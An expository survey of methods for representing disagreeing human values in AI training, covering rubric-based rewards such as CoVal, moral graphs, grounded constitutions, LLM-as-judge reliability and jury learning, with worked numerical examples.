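| Help as long as the advice stays within the law | Negative | No |

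The criteria for a moral objection and a neutral tone both had positive average ratings. Perhaps most participants wanted the chatbot to object calmly, or perhaps some wanted an objection and others wanted neutrality. The positive averages alone don't distinguish these cases, though the individual ratings might. CoVal-core drops both criteria, so a response that scolds the manager and one that calmly explains the law could both get full marks. Dropping them favours neither group and leaves tone to whatever else influences the chatbot's training.

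On another prompt, CoVal-core does favor one side of a disagreement. The user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in CoVal-full, the response should stick to those advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Under others, it should include relevant Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. CoVal-core drops the restriction to economics and requires the response to mention gender equality. It also requires a tone that neither praises nor condemns the practice, which partly satisfies people who wanted no judgment.

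Choosing criteria by their average rating favours those that nobody strongly opposes. Suppose nine of 16 participants rate a criterion +8 and the other seven rate it −8. Its average is 1, so a criterion that all 16 rate +2 would be chosen ahead of it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants, but under this rule even the criterion that a majority rates highest can be excluded if enough others oppose it.

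The check for compatibility also involves judgment. One parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under CoVal-core, the chatbot should avoid expressing personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Someone who accepts that moral claim may see no conflict between the two criteria, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs probably would.

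### How disagreement cancels out in the score

To score a response y with CoVal-full, the researchers use

score(y) = Σ_j c_j · m_j · n_j^(1/4) / (highest achievable total),

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, m_j is the criterion's average rating, and n_j is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives criteria with more raters more weight, but only slightly. Sixteen raters count twice as much as one.

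| Ratings of one criterion | Average | Fourth root of number of raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people give +5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Its author alone gives +10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 16 people give +2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 people give +8 and 6 give −8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 people give +8 and 8 give −8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 people give 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose one criterion for the pet question is "gives specific methods of mild discipline". If eight people who think like Daniel rate it +8 and eight who think like Ruth rate it −8, the criterion adds nothing to the score. The formula treats the most divisive criterion the same as one that nobody cares about, so some other criterion, such as clarity, decides which response wins.

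A reward model trained on an even split of votes would also give the two responses equal rewards. Unlike that model, CoVal-full still contains the ratings, so a developer can see that they are spread widely around zero, identify the criterion responsible, and score the responses separately for each group. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups or under different weights when a prompt divides people.

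The formula treats criteria that participants wrote themselves very differently, because only the person who wrote each one rates it. If Daniel writes the criterion about specific methods and rates it +8, it contributes 8 because Ruth can't oppose it, which is twice as much as a criterion that 16 people rate +2. If everyone saw the same six ready-made criteria and all six survived the cleaning, about nine of the 15 criteria for a typical prompt have only one rating. An unusual view can therefore have a lot of influence if a participant writes it down as a criterion, but may count for nothing if it was on the researchers' list and other people rejected it.

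CoVal-core uses a simpler score, the share of its criteria that a response meets, which ignores how strongly people felt. But its short list is easy to challenge. On the prompt about beliefs, GPT-5-Chat met two of the four criteria and GPT-5-Thinking met all four. One criterion asks the chatbot to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't do this can remove the criterion and recalculate, which raises GPT-5-Chat's score from 0.50 to 0.67 but leaves GPT-5-Thinking's at 1.00, so the ranking stays the same.

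Readers can also question individual verdicts. The researchers credit GPT-5-Chat with affirming the moral legitimacy of same-sex relationships, but the wording the model suggests leaves a blank for what the family believes. A stricter judge would lower its score to 0.25.

### What the validation can show

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. The participants ranked three responses per prompt for 140 of the prompts. The researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt and compared the result with the order given by the CoVal scores. CoVal-full matched the averaged ranking on 75% of pairs of responses and CoVal-core on 76%. Both versions predicted individual participants' choices just over 60% of the time.

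Part of the gap between those figures comes from disagreement among participants, since no single score can match people who want opposite things. If the majority has the same share m in every pair, a score that picks the majority's favourite in 75% of pairs will match individual choices at a rate of 0.75m + 0.25(1 − m). If that rate is 0.61, m is 0.72, so more than a quarter of the participants would disagree with the majority on each pair. The average share who disagree would be larger if the score made most of its mistakes on close votes.

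Neither figure shows whether the same people are always in the minority. If 100 people judge 20 pairs and split 65 to 35 every time, a score that always matches the majority agrees with the crowd on every pair and with 65% of individual choices. The minority could change at random, so that each person is in it about seven times, or it could be the same 35 people all 20 times. The averages are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to calculate the score's accuracy for each participant and check whether low accuracy clusters among people who share a view, a religion or a country.

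The choice of responses also made it hard for minority views to appear in the test. For each prompt, the researchers took the response that the original crowd had ranked first and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once to make it generally clearer and more helpful. Every option was therefore the crowd's favourite or a version of it, so someone who had preferred a completely different answer could no longer choose it.

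In the original survey, where the responses represented different points of view, agreement with the crowd was only 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. The same participants had supplied the criteria, which should have raised agreement. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the higher ones, since the two sets of responses differed in other ways. Still, the lower figures are more relevant to a developer who wants to know how well the rubrics work when people disagree about what kind of answer to give.

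CoVal-core did as well as CoVal-full after losing most of the criteria, but this is weak evidence that removing contested criteria did no harm. A criterion with strong support and equally strong opposition has an average near zero, so it barely affected the CoVal-full score, and removing it could hardly make the predictions worse.

### When one person's criteria outvote each other

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) gave the public more control over the criteria. They worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal to find out what makes a public space inclusive. Workshop participants came up with 634 concepts, which the group merged into 35 and then into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen participants then compared pairs of AI-generated images of streets and parks. For each pair, the website showed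 three random criteria, and the participant moved a slider towards the better image on at least one of them or left it in the middle.

The researchers trained an image generator on these judgments, using a method that needed a single winner for each pair. If a participant's criteria favoured different images, the researchers took a majority vote among the criteria. Suppose a wheelchair user finds the left image slightly more comfortable and inviting, but the right one far more accessible. The left image counts as the winner in the training data, even if the participant would never choose it. This resembles the discursive dilemma, except that all the votes come from one person.

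This loss happened before the researchers combined participants' views. Asking which image was better overall would have avoided it, because participants could have decided for themselves how much accessibility mattered. Criteria can therefore preserve less of participants' views than a holistic judgment if researchers collect a verdict on each criterion but never ask how important it is.

In 2,200 later comparisons, participants preferred the newly trained generator about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. Mushkani and colleagues take the neutral votes as a sign that the community's values are varied and often ambiguous. Some of the votes could reflect that, but one person's neutral vote doesn't show that people disagree with each other, and many of the images may just have looked alike. Prompts written by a language model produced more neutral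 votes than prompts written by people, which fits that explanation. The instructions also told participants to ignore people in the images, which probably made diversity hard to judge, since its definition included the representation of different groups.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the project, says that neutral votes should be kept for analysis because they may reflect ambiguity, trade-offs or conflicts of values. The training method did not use them. A later critique, *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026), suggests training a model with one output per criterion and reporting the neutral votes as a separate result.

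*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025), a related study, shows why it matters who applies a criterion. Twelve Montreal residents rated streets from 1 to 4. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street, Rue Commune, a 4 for accessibility, and wheelchair users gave it a 1. The average of those two ratings, 2.5, would describe the street badly for both groups. Each of these groups had only two people, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

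This disagreement probably came from differences in knowledge rather than values, since the wheelchair users knew about obstacles that the others had no reason to notice. Everyone might have agreed on a more precise criterion, such as "a wheelchair user can get along this street unaided". Such a criterion would protect the minority's judgment, which an average of general ratings would hide. Better wording would not resolve other disagreements. Some participants liked lively streets with flags and other signs of inclusion, while older residents tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding. When participants discussed their ratings in groups, they cleared up misunderstandings about things like ramps, but their differences over values remained.

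### Disagreements that may dissolve

Some people who seem to disagree may want things that a single response can provide. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this idea with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to when responding, and turned each person's answers into a short description called a values card.

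On abortion, some criteria from the interviews called for encouraging the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. Others called for helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience to talk to. The researchers associate the first kind with left-wing positions and the second with right-wing ones, but a chatbot could easily do both.

The researchers then looked at which values were wiser in which situations. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. They found the top value for each situation with PageRank, a method that search engines developed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A value ranks high if people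 consider it wiser than other values that rank high.

Afterwards, 89% of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers left out only about 4% of conflicts because nobody could find a value that both sides considered wiser. Three quarters of participants said they had gained respect for the others. These results suggest that part of the original disagreement came from the slogans people started with. But the researchers asked these questions only at the end, so the answers don't show how much anyone's views had changed. The paper also says in one place that 89% of people with a lower-ranked value endorsed the winning value over their own, which goes further than calling the ranking fair.

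In one published interview, a disagreement seemed to disappear when the question changed. The participant, a Christian, first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own experiences and then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but objected that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the moral graph was meant to provide a common standard for training. Her final answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

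Her original view about abortion is not on the card. The researchers would say that it was never a value, because they define values as what people attend to when making meaningful choices, and they treat statements like "Abortion is murder" as ideological. That definition works well for someone who has adopted a slogan without much thought, but badly for someone who has thought about abortion for years and believes it is wrong for everyone. Participants whose first messages were more ideological were just as likely to say that the method had captured their values, which is some evidence that it works for them too, but this participant's objection shows that it can still miss what matters most to a person.

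The stories may also have influenced the results. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit that a convincing story could sway participants. They could check this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and showing them to separate groups. If most people in one group thought that moving from discipline to curiosity made a parent wiser, and most people in the other thought the same about the reverse, the writing would explain the links.

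One advantage of the moral graph over an average rating is that a value can rise because of who indirectly supports it, as well as how many people vote for it. The researchers looked at 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one example, and the value came up in just 22% of those interviews, but it suggests that a pooling method can give more weight to relevant experience without choosing experts in advance, which would have helped the wheelchair users in Montreal.

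Researchers could test whether a disagreement has dissolved by showing people the chatbot's final response and asking whether they accept it, but Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet finished training a model on a moral graph. If the Christian participant was satisfied with the response, the process would have found something she cared about more than her opening statement, but if she still thought the chatbot was condoning murder, the process would have suppressed her view.

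### Constitutions built from people's reasons

A constitution, in this field, is a list of general principles that a developer uses to train a chatbot. An earlier method inferred the principles from people's preferences alone, but a preference can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both responses, the chatbot politely says it doesn't understand. An annotator preferred the longer response and explained in writing that the other sounded snarky and dismissive, especially when it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, the choice might look like a preference for detail.

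Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such explanations and from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. A language model turns these statements into principles, a program groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. For the general statements, the grouping is designed to keep distinct sets of values represented. The researchers then select five principles from each source.

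That selection can undo some of the protection for minorities. The researchers rank the groups of general statements by how similar the statements within each group are, as a rough measure of consensus. An idea that three people express in nearly the same words could therefore rank above one that 100 people support in many different ways. A minority view can have its own group and still not make the final list. Among the principles based on annotators' explanations, the researchers favour those that best predict people's preferences, which helps whatever most annotators wanted.

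When 51 people compared the whole constitution with one from the earlier method, 41 preferred the new one for themselves. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed almost no preference for either set, though they rated the older method's principles slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who saw both constitutions whole noticed what was missing from the older one, which is mostly about being clear and detailed and contains nothing about avoiding harm or bias. People rating one principle at a time couldn't object to an omission. CoVal's participants could at least write in what their list lacked.

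The new constitution would still disappoint some people. Many who preferred the older one wanted direct answers and expected it to provide them. A developer who trained one chatbot on the winning constitution would override that preference.

Agreement on a general principle can also hide disagreement about how to apply it. Ruth and Daniel could both support the principle "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and still disagree about whether the list of mild methods is harmful. When Bell and colleagues trained a model on their constitution, GPT-4.1-mini made these judgments rather than people. For each pair of responses, the program picked one principle at random, and GPT-4.1-mini decided which response followed it better.

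## Tests of automated graders and the rewards built on them

Bell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the responses, and many developers also have a language model write the criteria and set the weights. Researchers testing each of these steps have found that models write quite different criteria from people, that weights often don't have the effect one would expect from their values, and that checklists increase agreement among LLM judges much more than agreement between LLM judges and people.

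### Criteria written by a model

*AutoChecklist* (2026) is a software library of ten published methods for getting a language model to write a checklist, so developers can now generate criteria with very little work.

The experiment described earlier, in which two annotators worked from human and model-written rubrics, was a small part of *RubricBench*. The full benchmark has 1,147 items, each with a prompt, two responses and a record of which one people preferred. Annotators wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The researchers then asked language models to pick the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric.

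| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges did worse because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the response that people rejected was longer, better formatted or more confident. All seven judges scored higher with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Generating more rubrics per prompt didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32.

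The researchers also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh. Two annotators had independently written criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer kept only those with consensus and removed any that seemed subjective. If only one annotator had listed "gives the owner something usable", the reviewer would have dropped it, and it would count as a hallucination when a model proposed it.

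Some of the mismatches are matters of judgment. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the response to ask for the interest rate, while the model's rubric rewards a calculation that assumes 3%. There is good reason to ask, since a single deposit of 120,000 would grow to about 291,000 at 3% a year and 519,000 at 5%. But a careful evaluator might prefer a response that gives an estimate and states the assumed rate, and that response would lose marks under the human rubric.

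The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred response in 25% to 29% of safety pairs when it wrote its own rubrics, and in 89% to 91% when it used human ones. Picking at random would have given about 50%, so its own rubrics must have rewarded a different kind of response fairly consistently. The researchers say that the human rubrics specified when to refuse, unlike the models' rubrics. On the pet question, Daniel's list would probably score higher under a rubric without that criterion, and Ruth's warning under a rubric with it.

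Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied the criteria that 13 judge models apply when given none. They collected about 500 choices programmers made between two responses in each of three settings: automatic code completion, edits on request and chat. A language model and human annotators drew up a list of criteria by describing how the responses differed, and a language model scored every pair on each criterion. The researchers then estimated how much weight each criterion had in the programmers' choices and in each judge's.

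The judges and programmers gave significantly different weights to eight criteria. In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations of the code, while programmers favoured shorter ones. The judges also gave too little weight to details specific to the user's problem, and in the other two settings they undervalued clear, explicit code.

The size of these estimates depends partly on how random the choices are. If two evaluators have the same priorities but one makes twice as much random error, that evaluator's estimated weights will be about half as large. Some gaps may therefore arise only because programmers choose less consistently than models do. This can't explain the result on explanations, though, because random error doesn't reverse a preference.

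The study fitted one set of weights to all the programmers in each setting, so opposite preferences among them would cancel out. There is some evidence that their preferences differed. When other people judged 30 of the examples in each setting, the majority agreed with the original user's choice 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. These figures are rough because there were so few examples, but a judge that always matched the majority would still often pick differently from the original user.

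### Weights in practice

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained two versions of each of three chatbots, one with weights that GPT-4o chose for each criterion and one with equal weights. Compared with equal weights, GPT-4o's weights lowered one chatbot's average score across six benchmarks by 0.2 points and raised the others' by 0.6 and 0.9. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often work well. But similar average scores don't show that the two sets of weights would lead to the same answer for a pet owner.

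Their own method changes the weights automatically during training. Apart from a small constant, and before rescaling to keep the total the same, the new weight of criterion k is

w_k · (1 − P_k)²,

where w_k is the original weight and P_k measures how well the chatbot's current responses meet the criterion, from 0 to 1, with high-scoring responses counting more. Suppose Ruth and Daniel compromise by giving equal weight to "discourages harm" and "answers what the user asked". If P is 0.9 for harm and 0.5 for answering, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.25, and answering gets 96% of the weight.

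This approach beat the best fixed weights on every benchmark for all three chatbots, by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points. The weights would move back if the responses became more harmful, so the compromise still has some influence. But at any given moment, the chatbot may be training on priorities that neither Ruth nor Daniel accepted. The method also puts the most weight on whichever criteria remain unmet. That makes sense if they are just hard to meet, but a criterion can also remain unmet because it conflicts with something else people want.

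Even fixed weights can have unintended effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines automated judges whose score for a criterion depends on how much more probable a "yes" answer is than a "no". It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, so criteria with equal weights can have very unequal effects.

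For one judge, Mistral-7B, gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Suppose the harm criterion has a gain one standard deviation below average (12.7) and the answering criterion has a gain one standard deviation above (31.2). The rubric for the pet question weighted them 1.0 and 0.7, so their real influence is 12.7 and 21.8. On average, the list now scores higher than the warning, even though the judge can detect which criteria each response meets and the rubric still gives harm more weight.

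Plain yes/no verdicts have the same problem. A judge's gain on a criterion is the share of satisfactory responses it passes minus the share of unsatisfactory ones it passes. A judge that passes 95% of satisfactory responses and 5% of unsatisfactory ones has a gain of 0.90, while one that passes 80% and 40% has a gain of 0.40. Xie and colleagues found more mismatches between a model and people on softer criteria, so those criteria probably lose the most influence.

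Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain restores the intended weights, but it can make the ranking less accurate. When Fan and colleagues rescaled scores using the correct verdicts, the share of response groups that Mistral-7B ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that stretching the scores of a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Fan and colleagues had more success with a method that caps how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

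A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict can ignore the criteria's weights. In one *RubricBench* example, the human-written rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response didn't provide it, but still chose that response because its explanation was better. In another example, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric.

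### Checklists as a way to apply criteria

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether checklists make LLM judges more consistent. People divided broad qualities such as fluency into narrower ones and wrote yes/no questions about them. GPT-4o then added more questions and filtered the full set. Twelve models used the questions to evaluate summaries and conversations, and each text's score was the share of questions answered yes.

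With the checklist, agreement between the models rose by 0.45 on average, but their match with human ratings improved much less. The average correlation with human ratings across the 12 models was 0.48 for summaries and 0.56 for conversations, up from 0.40 and 0.48 with G-Eval, a method in which models give ratings on a numerical scale. Agreement and correlation are different statistics, so the increases aren't strictly comparable. Still, the checklist mainly made the models more like one another.

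This result is expected given the checklist's design. A model's overall rating for fluency depends on what it includes in fluency, how much weight it gives each part, and how good a text must be to earn a 4. The checklist fixes the first two and replaces the scale with a count, so models can differ only in their answers to individual questions.

The filter also dropped any question unless a yes meant higher quality, much as Wainer advised dropping measures whose direction is unknown. It would drop "Does the response give specific methods of discipline?" because Daniel counts a yes as a merit and Ruth counts it as a fault.

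In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found that the benefits of checklists depended on the task. Eight models judged each item ten times without a checklist, and the researchers added one only where a model's verdicts varied enough. They tested six ways of writing checklists, giving 48 combinations of model and method. Selective use of checklists made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 when models chose between two responses, and in none when they rated single responses from 1 to 5.

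Human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the paired comparisons. The three experts who supplied the ratings agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones. Checklists therefore helped only where people already shared a standard. But comparing pairs and rating responses are different tasks, so the experiment can't show that human disagreement is why checklists didn't help with the ratings.

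For the rating task, Furuhashi and colleagues also classed individual checklist items as positive if including them brought a small model's scores closer to the human ones, and negative if removing them did. Of 102 negative items that a model had written, 75 matched an item that people had written for the same prompt, compared with 29 of the 56 positive items.

The researchers suspect that human ratings are inconsistent. The experts may also have agreed that the item mattered but given it little weight when they rated the whole response, or the small model may have applied some items badly. Whatever the cause, a developer who deleted every item that worsened the match with average human scores would delete many criteria that people thought worth including.

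### Agreement among judges

Language models may agree because they all recognise good work or because similar training has given them the same blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations. It covers 15 models and 27 modified versions of some of them. For its best comparison of models with people, three people and five models scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages.

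The table gives the average correlation between two models, between two people, and between a model and a person. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| What they scored | Two models | Two people | Model and person | Average of unlimited models, with one person | Average of two people, with a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
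| Whether the answer invents information | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Whether it does the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On acceptable language, models agreed with one another as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. Adding more models would not have fixed this. If all the models have similar correlations, the average of n of them correlates with one person at

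r_MP · √n / √(1 + (n − 1) · r_MM),

where r_MP is the correlation between a model and a person and r_MM is the correlation between two models. As n grows, this approaches r_MP / √r_MM, or 0.35 for acceptable language. The average of just two people would do better, at 0.43. Averaging removes the models' separate errors but leaves the ones they share.

Models did much better at judging whether an answer met the task's requirements, which evaluators could check. On that question, a large enough panel of models would predict one person's scores slightly better than two other people would. This supports using LLM judges for rubric items such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents", but not for ones such as "is clear".

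The gap was larger for medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When models chose the better of two answers, they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at 0.128. Training three of the models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but barely improved how well their scores followed people's. The gap may be smaller for newer models or for English, because the five models in the table include older ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and all the answers were in Indian languages.

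High agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that a criterion is uncontroversial, because people may be evenly split on a response that every model scores the same way.

### Items with several defensible ratings

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe a problem with comparing LLM judges to people. Developers usually ask several people to rate each item, combine their answers into one "gold" label, and choose the LLM judge that best matches those labels. But a single careful rater may think that both yes and no are reasonable answers to a question, and a form that accepts only one answer hides this.

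The researchers distinguish the set of answers that a person would endorse after careful thought, the set that the person actually reports, and the single answer that the person gives when forced to choose. Carelessness can separate the first two, and the need to choose separates the last two. Mathematically, if θ lists how common each carefully considered set is, the distribution of forced answers is

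O = F · E · θ,

where E contains the chances of careless errors and F contains the chances of picking each answer from a set.

Suppose 100 careful people consider whether a response "discourages harm to the animal". Forty would accept only yes, 20 only no, and 40 either answer. If those who accept either answer say yes three quarters of the time, there are 70 yeses. Now suppose an LLM judge, asked 100 times, accepts the same answers in the same proportions but answers yes only a quarter of the time when it would accept either. It gives 50 yeses and appears to disagree with people, although it differs only in how often it picks yes when both answers are acceptable. Another judge that accepted only yes 70 times and only no 30 times would match the human total exactly, although 40 of the people would accept either answer and it never would.

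In a test with five commercial models and a dataset about toxic comments, the judge researchers chose by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose when they allowed for several reasonable answers. The researchers recommend asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable, much as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia.

Their model assumes that everyone has the same chance of making each careless error and of choosing each answer from a given set. This is doubtful for contested items. Ruth and Daniel might both consider yes and no reasonable, but Ruth might always choose the more cautious answer. The model would treat her habit as part of a random choice that everyone makes the same way.

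### Dropping the responses that judges dispute

The choice of judge also affects how well the trained chatbot performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics to train the same small chatbot under five judges. Depending on the judge, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, the medical test described earlier, up from 0.257 before training.

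The judge also affected answer length. On a sample of HealthBench prompts, 4% of the chatbot's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters before training. After training, 97% reached it under one judge and 16% under another. Human annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be, but here the choice of judge determined the length without any input from users. Under a third judge, adding a length penalty cut the share of responses at the limit from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the score.

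Liu and colleagues then combined two judges, adjusting for how sure each one was and how far they disagreed. Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and the method calculates its average rating and the variance. The judge's confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + variance),

and the reward is the average of the two ratings, weighted by confidence. If one judge is certain of a 4, its variance is 0 and its confidence is 1. If the other is torn equally between 1 and 5, its average is 3, its variance is 4 and its confidence is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / 1.2, or 3.83, whereas a simple average would be 3.5.

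The second part of the method removes responses on which the judges differ too much. For one pair of judges rating from 1 to 10, that meant a gap of at least three points. The method gives such a response the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

For that pair, a simple average of the judges' ratings produced a chatbot that scored 0.307, between the scores obtained with each judge alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreements raised the score to 0.347. The best version that combined dropping with confidence weighting reached 0.364. On a science test, the gain over the best single judge was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412.

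Higher scores aren't enough to tell whether the method removed noise or contested responses. GPT-4o-mini alone graded the HealthBench answers, so the score could have risen because the judges' random errors had less influence, or because the chatbot received fewer rewards based on a standard that GPT-4o-mini doesn't share.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that LLM judges often score the same text differently when they judge it again. But a judge's split between 1 and 5 might also reflect a real conflict, in which some readers would find the response excellent and others harmful. The confidence formula reduces the judge's influence by the same amount in both cases.

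Suppose one judge gives Daniel's list for the pet question a 9 and the other gives it a 2, while both give the warning a 7 and a flat refusal a 5. A simple average would score the list 5.5, below the average for the three responses, so training would discourage it. Dropping the list avoids that penalty, but training still encourages the warning, which over many rounds can become so common that the list almost disappears.

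Now suppose both judges give the list a 3, in line with Ruth's view. Their ratings match, so the method keeps the response and training discourages it, even if half the public agrees with Daniel. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest this could happen often on subjective criteria. A method that uses disagreement between two models as a proxy for disagreement between people can miss contested responses and discard uncontroversial ones.

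A researcher could test the method by having both the judges and a group of people score samples of dropped and kept responses twice. If the gaps between the judges' scores mostly disappear the second time, the method was removing noise. If the dropped responses also divide people consistently, the method was probably removing legitimate disagreement.

### How rubric rewards compare with reward models

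*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a large rubric can reproduce the rankings of ordinary reward models. A language model turned the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into 329 criteria, and the researchers used the 89 that mattered most for their tests. Three smaller models scored responses on these criteria and ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each model's rankings, so the weights came from language models, not people.

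One test used prompts for which the more helpful response was also the less safe one, as in Ruth and Daniel's dispute. For two of the three models, the rubric's rankings agreed with those of established reward models about as often as the reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the third model and on other kinds of prompt. So a detailed rubric can, on at least some prompts, come close to the standard that a reward model learns from preferences. If that standard favours the majority, the rubric probably will too.

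The rubric was much easier to adjust. When the researchers raised the weight on helpfulness and retrained the chatbots, the responses became more helpful and more harmful. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the chatbots' political lean, including on topics absent from their training. Changing an ordinary reward model would usually require new preference data. With adjustable weights, a developer could train one chatbot for Ruth and another for Daniel, though each would still apply one standard to all its users.

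Gaebler and colleagues also found that rubrics can keep some preferences out of the reward. They altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots, while rubric rewards passed on very little. One criterion measured whether a chatbot treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited, so the rubric could not directly reward stereotypes.

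That is an advantage when the missing preference is a prejudice, but the same restriction can exclude a reasonable minority view. If 30% of annotators want medical answers to mention the cost of treatment and no criterion covers cost, changing the weights can't represent their view unless another criterion correlates with it. A reward model trained on the same annotators' preferences could learn something about cost, although the majority's preferences might still outweigh theirs.

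Similar rankings also don't show how varied a chatbot's answers will be after training. Huang and colleagues report benchmark scores, Liu and colleagues also report response length, and Gaebler and colleagues measure political lean, helpfulness and harmfulness. None of these measures shows how many different positions a chatbot takes when it answers the same contested prompt repeatedly, so they can't settle whether rubric rewards or preference rewards narrow its answers more.

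To find out, a developer could train two copies of one chatbot, one with a rubric reward and the other with a preference reward, building both rewards from the same annotators' judgments. The developer would then ask each copy the pet question 100 times and count the warnings and lists. If the original chatbot gave 55 warnings and 45 lists, a copy that gave 80 warnings and 20 lists would have kept more of Daniel's view than one that gave 98 warnings and 2 lists. Counting different wordings would not be enough, since 100 differently worded warnings would all give Ruth's answer.

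## Reward models that predict the spread of judgments

Some methods try to keep Daniel's view in the reward without asking anyone to state criteria. They predict how each evaluator would judge a new response, or how widely people's judgments would vary. So far these predictions are rough, and a developer still needs a rule for choosing a response when the model predicts disagreement.

### Jury learning

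*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a system's operator decide whose judgments count. The researchers tested the idea with a dataset of 107,620 online comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators each rated at least 20 comments and reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time.

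The method has three steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It works like a film recommendation system, combining the comment's text with the annotator's groups and personal rating history.
2. The operator fills the seats on a jury, usually 12, by naming individuals or describing the kind of person who should sit in each seat.
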